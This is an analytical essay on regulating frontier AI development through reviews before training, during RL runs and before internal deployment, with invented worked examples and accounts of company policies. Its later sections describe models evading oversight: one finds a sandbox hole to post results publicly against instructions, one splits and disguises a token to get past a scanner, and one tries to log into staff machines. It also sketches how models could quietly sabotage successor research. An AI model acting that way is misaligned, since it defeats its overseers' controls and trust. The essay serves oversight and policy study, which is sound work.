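Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his own outline for federal legislation. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that companies can build AI safely. But he now thinks that development has to slow down enough for people to steer it. His five principles are:

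1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to make serious incidents public.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use, following a clear procedure.
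3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors would have access similar to an employee's.
4. **Speed limits on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain capability without matching standards of safety and security.

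These details come from Mynavi News. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) adds that Amodei would model the embedded evaluators on bank supervision. He also argued that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that breaks the rules can endanger the public even if most others behave well.

This differs considerably from Anthropic's June proposal, which concentrated on blocking deployment. It combines several of the positions above, since officials could intervene in training, internal use or release, and the fifth principle is based on capability. It also reverses part of the October draft. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states are largely free to exceed, and he wants companies that comply with that law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

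But a power to block is weaker than a gate, because work continues until an official objects. As Mynavi News describes the principles, only the fourth requires a company to wait for a fixed period. If officials were short of staff, a risk assessment could go unread while the training run it described went ahead. A bill based on these principles would need to specify whether a company may proceed if officials don't respond.

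thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the list but sees little in it that would force an unwilling company to behave. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules and revealed nothing. He thinks that Anthropic has already shown how, by writing one safety framework for SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The major developers also already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

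Bullock agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. Common Dreams (2026) quotes his complaint that the company has supported only one federal bill, its own October draft, which did not do what Amodei's essay describes. He suggested that someone write the strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities as chief executive.

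### The case that no gate is enough

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a ban on self-improving AI, along with mandatory liability and criminal penalties, as Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* reports.

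The best argument for a ban comes from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project. They argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict the dangers a model might pose. Companies could then continue doing dangerous work with regulatory approval. If Westover and Sheffield are right, their argument counts against a release gate as much as a training gate, because the main advantage of waiting for release is that the tests are supposed to be informative by then.

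The argument is strong for models much more capable than people, but it seems overstated for today's models. Testers regularly find real faults, and even an imperfect review of OpenAI's shared server in June could have stopped a dangerous test without any theory of what future models will do.

A ban would also require review. Somebody would have to decide whether a new model surpassed human abilities, ideally before its developer finished building it, and would need a threshold, tests and access to the training run to do so. The temporary pause would end when Congress passed comprehensive rules, which would have to specify who reviews what, and when.

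Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would get ahead is a reason not to stop alone, but it is a weaker reason to oppose a pause that included China. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country took part. thezvi also thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei suggests, and so has more time to be careful.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a typical frontier project has a 1% chance of causing serious harm during training, a 2% chance during internal deployment and a 5% chance after release, for a total of 8 percentage points of risk. A review before training catches 20% of bad projects, because the reviewer has little evidence to work with. A review before release catches 60%. Catching a project means stopping it, or having the developer fix it, in time to prevent any later harm.

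| Reviews | Risk averted before release (points) | Risk averted after release (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Before release only | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The training review alone averts 20% of all 8 points of risk, or 1.6. The release review alone averts 60% of the 5 points that remain after release, or 3.0. With both, the training review averts 1.6 points and leaves 4 points of risk after release. The release review then averts 60% of those 4, or 2.4, so the two reviews together avert 4.0 points and leave half the original risk.

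On these numbers, a regulator who could afford only one review should put it before release. The answer changes if models become more dangerous during development. Let x be the risk before release, now 3%. The training review averts 20% of (x + 5), and the release review still averts 3.0:

0.2 × (x + 5) = 3.0, so x = 10.

The two reviews avert the same amount of harm when the risk before release is 10%, and the training review is better when that risk is higher. The choice also depends on how good the tests are. If Westover and Sheffield are right and release reviewers catch less than 32% of bad projects, the training review is better even at the original levels of risk.

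The example assumes that the reviews fail independently. In practice, the training review might catch only the obvious cases, which the release review would also catch. The two reviews together would then avert 3.6 points, so the training review would add only 0.6.

It also treats the 20% as a single figure, which is probably an important mistake, because a reviewer can inspect a sandbox before training much better than they can predict a model's abilities. Suppose the earlier reviewer looks only at containment and prevents 60% of the harm before release but none of the harm after it. This review averts 1.8 points, only slightly more than before. But because it no longer overlaps with the release review, the two together avert 4.8 points.

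### The cost of delay and of wrongly stopped runs

The example so far has treated reviews as free. The figures below, which add their costs, are also invented. Suppose a serious harm costs $10 billion, so that reducing its risk by one percentage point is worth $100 million. Each review takes 30 days. A day of delay costs $2 million before training and $5 million before release, when the developer has spent more and customers are waiting. The training reviewer wrongly stops one project in 25, at a cost of $500 million each time. The release reviewer has better evidence and wrongly stops one in 50, but each mistake costs $2 billion.

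| Average per project, $ million | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Value of harm averted | 160 | 300 |
| Cost of delay | 60 | 150 |
| Cost of wrongly stopped projects | 20 | 40 |
| Net benefit | 80 | 110 |

Both reviews are worth having on their own. But if a release review already exists, adding the training review averts only one more point of risk, worth $100 million, at a cost of about $80 million. It stops being worthwhile if it takes more than about 40 days. (This ignores a small saving, since a project stopped before training never needs a release review.)

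Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends far more on the cost of a serious harm than on any of the other figures. If a serious harm would cost $1 billion, neither review would be worth doing, but at $100 billion both clearly would be, and a few weeks' delay would hardly matter. People who disagree about gates often disagree mainly about this cost, even when they seem to be arguing about procedure.

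Wrongly stopped projects are hard to count because nobody sees what they would have become. The Blaze's column uses GPT-2 as a warning. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of that model over fears of fake news, impersonation and spam, and today it looks primitive. The example is fair, but it concerns a delayed release. Because the model already existed, researchers could study it, and OpenAI published the full version later that year. If a reviewer had refused to let OpenAI train GPT-2, nobody could have shown that the fear was exaggerated. A mistaken refusal before training wastes less than one before release, but it is also much harder to discover and correct.

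A delay mostly hurts the developer and its customers, while the harm it could prevent may fall on someone else. Hugging Face, for example, gained nothing from OpenAI's test. A developer weighing delay against harm would probably count the whole delay and only part of the damage, which is a good reason to let someone else decide, even someone who knows less about the model.

### What the choice turns on

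The most important unknown is how much of the risk comes before release. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that this risk isn't negligible, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many agents developers ran at each stage. Developers have those records, and they would be a good choice if a regulator could require only one new disclosure before designing a gate.

A regulator could test how much reviewers can find before training. It could collect the plans for past training runs, including some that went badly, remove anything that gives away the outcome, and ask reviewers which runs they would have stopped. The results would be rough, because reviewers might have read about the famous cases and there aren't many runs to use, but they would be better than guessing at 20%.

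The choice also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. If a release review misses a problem, the company may still be able to withdraw the model, but withdrawal won't help once someone has stolen the weights or the company has published them. The more a project relies on keeping its weights secret, the more a reviewer should check before those weights exist.

A gate has less effect if other developers carry on without one. A careful company that waits while its rivals continue may lose its lead to a less careful one, and the delay would then only move the risk elsewhere. National rules can solve this within one country. Between countries, large training runs are probably easier to count than internal tests, so an international agreement might have to begin by gating training, even if most of the evidence comes later.

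## Review before and during training

Before a training run starts, a reviewer can examine only plans, forecasts and computer systems. Once training begins, the reviewer can also examine the model, but it keeps changing during the review.

### What a developer can argue before the run

A safety case for a training run has to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was written with decisions about both training and deployment in mind, but some of the arguments it describes are hard to make that early. Nobody can show that a model is trustworthy before it has done anything, and an argument that it will be unable to cause a catastrophe depends entirely on a forecast. The most solid argument is control, which means that the developer could contain the model and would notice if it misbehaved. The cluster, the network and the monitors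 already exist, so people can test them by attacking them and report the results.

A reviewer can also examine the training tasks before training starts. In the Hugging Face case, agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. A reviewer could ask for a list of such tasks and ask what an agent is likely to try when it gets stuck. These questions matter even more in training than in testing, because a task that rewards a forbidden workaround teaches the model to look for others.

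OpenAI now believes that frontier models should train without live internet access. To test this isolation, teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be unable to contact. These tests are much better evidence of isolation than a network diagram. But the training run is meant to produce a stronger model, which might get past barriers that stopped the existing ones.

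Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning, and the sequence of events. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which gives a developer a reason to leave some work unmonitored. So a reviewer should check which work the system covers as well as how well it detects problems.

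The weights need protection from the first day because a thief can copy an unfinished model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. The company also assesses how major algorithmic advances would affect safety and monitoring before using them in training. This design-stage review addresses the worry Feakins and colleagues raised about architectures that hide a model's reasoning.

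The safety case should also name the person who can stop the training run overnight and include evidence that they have tested their ability to do so.

### How forecasts are made, and how far they miss

Developers forecast a large model from small ones. They train a series of small models by the same method, measure how well each predicts text, and extend the curve. The usual measure is loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a lower figure is better. Loss tends to fall smoothly as computing power, C, increases:

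L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

L∞ is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and the developer fits a and b to the small runs. Suppose L∞ is 1.0, and runs using 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing had losses of 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4. The loss above 1.0 halves each time computing grows a hundredfold, so the forecast loss for a run of 1,000,000 units is 1.2.

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing, according to its 2023 technical report on the model.

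A reviewer needs to know what the model can do, and loss is only loosely related to that. A fairly small improvement at each step of a long task can greatly increase how often the model completes it. Suppose that breaking into a server takes 20 steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of its attempts (0.9^20). If training raises its reliability to 97% per step, it succeeds in about 54%.

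In a 2024 study, David Owen of the research group Epoch AI measured the errors in forecasts of benchmark scores. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing, forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks and by about 18 for individual tasks. The larger error is the relevant one for reviewers, who usually care about individual tasks, such as finding a software flaw.

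People who forecast without a curve have done worse. In 2021, forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was 50%.

Scaling curves of this kind mostly describe pretraining. What a model gains from RL depends heavily on the tasks and tools used, so a forecast based on earlier runs with different tasks is less reliable. Behaviour is even harder to predict. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recounts from The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. A plan that relied on each version behaving better than the last would have been wrong.

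A reviewer can still use a poor forecast by planning for the upper end of its range. If the developer expects a model to score 40% on a hacking test, stronger safeguards become mandatory at 50%, and such forecasts are off by 18 points on average, the model could easily reach the threshold. The safeguards should then be ready before the training run.

### Doing most of the work before the final run

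Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, offer a way to turn a forecast into a decision. They wrote the framework for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and it places most of the work before the final training run:

1. Set a risk tolerance. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
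2. Write out how the harm could happen, step by step, and estimate the probability of each step.
3. Choose risk indicators, such as the model's score on certain tasks, and control indicators, such as how often containment holds. Each level of risk requires a matching level of control.
4. Use scaling laws to predict which controls the finished model will need.

During training, the developer only has to measure the risk indicators and do open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers missing from the risk model. If the developer can't achieve the required controls, development stops until it can.

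An example with invented numbers shows how to combine the indicators. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance per year that an agent in training breaks into an outside organisation. If tests suggest that an uncontrolled agent has a 5% chance of doing so, the controls can fail no more than one time in five. If that chance rises to 50% at a later checkpoint, they can fail no more than one time in fifty. The developer can calculate both limits before the run, which avoids leaving an expensive cluster idle while people debate them.

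The probabilities are the weak part. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points, but experts may have little basis for an answer. The risk model can also go out of date. Once AI models could read very long documents, they could learn about biology while in use, so what they had learned in training mattered less.

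Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as the FAA does for aircraft by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator has done this for AI, so they ask developers to state their own. They also acknowledge that few safeguards exist against the worst risks. A developer that fails the test may therefore have to limit the model's abilities.

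Karnofsky favours rough commitments that companies keep revising, and thinks mature risk research could easily take decades. He thinks critics should focus less on missing rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

His argument is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but not to delay the work. A developer with only rough estimates can write them down before the run, and will learn more from them than from estimates it chose after seeing the results.

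### OpenAI's guidelines for RL training

OpenAI's guidelines, published at the end of September 2026, put some of this into practice. Before a team starts or continues any frontier RL run, it must document why the run is safe, covering alignment, containment and monitoring (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately activate its plan for pausing all the affected training.

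IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders of a training run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Staff should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as grading other models or generating their training data, so they can remove its influence. The Indian Express reports that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set limits on that recognition beyond which work cannot proceed.

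Giving each reviewer a veto can stop many more bad plans. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of recognising a bad plan. If one veto is enough, they stop 66% of bad plans, but if two must agree, they stop only 22%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the three read the same documents and talk to each other. Single vetoes also stop more good runs. The head of research may be judging a run they are responsible for.

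The dissenting report may be the most valuable part. Everyone who handled the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was safe, and nobody was assigned to argue otherwise. But OpenAI's dissenter works for the same company as the training team and may want to join that team later, which could make them less willing to criticize it.

The guidelines don't cover pretraining or deployment, and they give no outside reviewer a veto. Auditors should get enough access to check the case, and an internal oversight body such as the board's safety committee should be able to read it, but the company's executives keep the power to refuse. In its account of the three stages from November, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

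thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He would also treat any attempt at serious misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up. He doubts that working through a list of safeguards, however good, would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. That doubt seems reasonable, since a list can only contain the dangers somebody has thought of. For the runs of 2026 the list would still have been useful, because several of the failures were ordinary ones.

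### Where to put hold points during a run

A review during training doesn't always have to stop the run. In pretraining, a developer can copy a checkpoint and let reviewers test the copy while training continues. The model isn't yet acting on computers, so if the tests go badly, the developer has mainly wasted some computing, provided the weights are secure. Hold points matter most in RL, where the model acts throughout training. If an RL run continues during a ten-day review, other people are exposed for ten more days to whatever worried the reviewers.

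**Computing power** is easy to measure and hard to dispute. In the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised tests at least every time effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. Anthropic's first policy used a factor of four. Doubling leaves a long gap at the end. In a 100-day run at constant speed, scheduled tests would fall on about days 12, 25 and 50, then not again until the run finished, even though the model is most capable in the second half. Equal intervals would be better, but even then, a small amount of RL on hacking tasks can matter more than a large amount of pretraining.

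Reviews on fixed dates cover models that nobody plans to release, and a company can't avoid them by calling a model a prototype. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used this approach, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. However, scheduled reviews can miss problems that arise between dates. A review that covered February and March could not have examined the May runs in which OpenAI's agents first got around their network restrictions.

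**Capability thresholds** come closest to measuring the danger itself, but only if the measurement works. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the answer depended heavily on how METR chose to analyse the results. A rule that stopped training at a certain task length would have had no firm number to use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

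Tying the threshold to the checkpoint used to test the sandbox avoids part of this problem. The safety case covers models up to about that checkpoint's level. When a new checkpoint does clearly better at break-out tests, the run should stop until the team has repeated its attack on the sandbox with the new model. The team can decide whether the old evidence still applies without having to judge whether the model is dangerous in general.

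**New tools or access.** A reviewer can easily tell whether someone has given a model web search or new credentials, and the change directly affects what the model could damage. The main difficulty is that researchers change tools so often that a reviewer who has to approve every change will soon approve them without reading. Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them, as they did through OpenAI's package server.

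**Alerts.** An alert means something has happened, so it is better evidence than a forecast. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. But an alert can come too late, and a person can acknowledge it and let the run continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders investigated an alert and advised that the run could continue. The rule has to cover both who must stop the work and who may restart it.

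For RL, alerts and changes in access seem the best main triggers for review, because they depend least on predicting what the model can do. A maximum time between reviews would cover runs in which nothing seems to happen. Compute is a more useful trigger in pretraining, where there is little else to count.

### Two pauses that companies imposed on themselves

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training of the newest models it planned to deploy. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and have red teams attack them. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Both pauses followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

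OpenAI also stopped work in research clusters where frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI let jobs resume only after assessing them individually, and that many Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Assessing jobs individually is a good way to resume work because a mistaken approval affects only one job. OpenAI acknowledged that the process brought significant costs and delays to its research.

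But OpenAI set the conditions and decided when it had met them. In September, a model in training still reached the internet through the DNS fault. An outside reviewer might also have missed the fault, but would have had less reason to want training to resume.

Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur. Amodei called six weeks substantial because often only a few months separate the leading American companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he told readers Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety".

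Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new, more advanced model to help develop its successors, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. This hold point is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and a problem that develops slowly might not appear in two weeks.

Outsiders could better judge whether the delay should end in January if Anthropic published what it needs to achieve, such as a break-out test the cluster must survive or a share of critical systems it must have moved. thezvi objects more fundamentally that Amodei has to assume careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, which thezvi doubts for much more capable models. Even if Amodei is wrong about those models, six weeks of security work should still make theft less likely.

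### Embedded assessors

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that safety work needed time to catch up, and he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal:

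| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Model evaluations, attacks on models, alignment | Early stage, with narrower access and publication rights |
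| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run so far | One run; narrower than METR proposed |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |

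METR's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to a review during training. According to thezvi, METR's staff can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the training run, and choose what to look for within the agreed scope. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague.

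Excluding model architecture matters for a training review because a reviewer would want to know before a run whether a new design hides the model's reasoning. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share the information after an internal check when the stakes justify it, but Anthropic still judges the stakes itself.

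The assessors' right to publish was long disputed. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Under the terms Anthropic announced ten days later, it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

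Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times.

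Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, who could help them find their blind spots. thezvi points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, who saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise. Balesni is in dispute with the company, but the published terms support his main point.

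Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the promise, but the team has only six researchers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs noted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. The team could instead follow one training run from its safety case to its final checkpoint, accepting that it will miss other things.

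Neither company has given its assessors the power to stop a run. An assessor who finds a serious problem during training can tell the company and later the public, but a report published months afterwards won't affect that run. The simplest improvement would be to let an assessor trigger a short hold, perhaps 72 hours, during which the company must respond to the concern in writing. The company would still decide whether to continue the run.

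### Signs of a failing review

The date on the safety case is the easiest sign to check. OpenAI requires a safety case before a team starts or continues a run. "Continues" made sense for runs already under way when the rule appeared, but if teams still rely on it a year later, they are writing their cases after they have begun the work, spent money and made promises about a launch. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, described a culture of "perpetual sprints" when he resigned. Reviewers working at that pace will find it hard to ask for another month.

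A record with no refusals is also suspicious, but only after enough runs. Suppose a competent reviewer would refuse one run in ten. The chance of no refusals is then 59% after five runs and 12% after 20. A company may do only a few large runs a year, so outsiders should also ask how often the review changed something. A reviewer who regularly makes teams remove a task or close a network connection may never need to refuse a run. If 20 plans passed unchanged, the review is probably ineffective.

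Before each run, the developer could record a range for every important test, chosen to contain the result 90% of the time, so that its forecasts are easy to check afterwards. If the ranges were accurate and the results independent, three or more of ten results would fall outside their ranges only about 7% of the time, so that many misses suggests overconfidence. The next safety case should then use wider ranges, which would usually mean stronger safeguards, to avoid repeating the same errors with a more capable model.

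It is also a bad sign when a company changes its conditions just as a model is about to meet them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level of dangerous capability, and the tests that would give early warning of it, before training models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter protections of that lower level, but without the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024, and that the current version did define the next thresholds in general terms. The revision came well before the release and may have been sensible, but a reviewer should still keep a copy of the rules that applied when a run was planned, and ask the developer to justify any change that made the run easier to approve.

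## Review before internal deployment

A company's staff usually get a new model before anyone outside does. Good isolation can keep a model away from almost everything valuable during training, but staff can't do much real work with a model that is so cut off. Internal deployment therefore deliberately gives it access to company code, messages and infrastructure. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI first concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs because they could combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

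Employees could misuse a model that is deployed internally. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of released models. A malicious employee could use one to organise a cyberattack. No customer, and perhaps no outside tester, has seen the model yet, so warnings have to come from employees.

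The new model may also monitor its successor or write code for it. Transformer describes how a capable model could quietly sabotage that research by changing a few figures or steering researchers towards dead ends, and the damage could outlast the model.

### What the safety case has to add

OpenAI's September guidelines cover only RL training, as The Indian Express notes, so a team that followed them would still have to write most of the case for internal use. It would need to add claims such as these:

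- The model's accounts reach only the systems its work requires, and the model can't change the monitors, alerts or logs.
- The model respects its user's restrictions for as long as a session will last, which means that some tests have to last as long.
- Monitors recognise a harmful series of steps even if each step looks acceptable, and somebody can stop the session in time.
- Staff can trace and undo whatever the model contributes to a successor, including code, training data and grades.
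- No employee acting alone can remove the safeguards or copy the weights.

The fourth claim is probably the hardest to support. Reversing a bad code change is easy, but a model trained on doctored data may need retraining. The company can get evidence by planting hidden flaws in code and measuring how many its checks catch. The strength of the claim depends on both this detection rate and how staff respond to the flaws they find. Suppose the checks catch nine in ten flaws and a model tries to insert 20. If staff fix each one they find as an ordinary bug, about two will get through. If they stop the model at the first flaw they catch, there is a 90% chance that none will.

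*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that developers be able to detect when AI agents misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

In its risk report for February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. A reviewer with the power to refuse approval would have had grounds to ask for a stronger argument, although METR's conclusion doesn't mean the risk was high. METR published its review in May, three months after the date of the report, which is too slow for a review that deployment has to wait for.

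### The review between OpenAI's first two stages

Since November 2026, OpenAI has described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal deployment. Reviewers examine the model and its safeguards, and assess whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Because they consider access, a model that passed with a few tools should need another review before it gets many more.

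OpenAI also evaluates how easily monitors can spot unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. The company now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. IT之家 reports that OpenAI focuses at this stage on attempts to bypass restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

These are sensible things to examine, but OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. California receives only confidential summaries of the risks from internal deployment.

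### The model OpenAI withdrew and restored

Tests before internal deployment can miss failures, as they did with the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from staff. In May the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI later gave examples of the missed failures.

In one case, an unreleased OpenAI model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked the submission, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this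 model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and submitted the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen it. Several later records built on the idea, including one submitted by Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when needed. It wrote in its reasoning, and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

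Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. By 20 July, several weeks after some staff regained access, the company had seen no serious circumvention.

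The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around failures like these. A reviewer should hold some cases back and test on those. OpenAI also made its own judgement that the missed actions were "low severity". One was an attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason, and another was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue, and a user who is waiting for a result may be too willing to dismiss the alarm.

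Still, OpenAI found these problems because it started with a limited deployment and monitored it. A review held before any staff use would probably have approved the model, since the company's tests showed nothing wrong. Approval at this stage should therefore cover only a limited trial, with a second review before most staff get access.

### How much AI research the models do

This review matters more when a model contributes more to its successor. According to Transformer, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, and OpenAI has said that the share of its computing power spent on writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure directly measures a model's contribution to research, because an engineer may still choose what to build and reject most of what the model writes.

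To measure the effect on progress, METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Taken literally, those figures mean that without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace.

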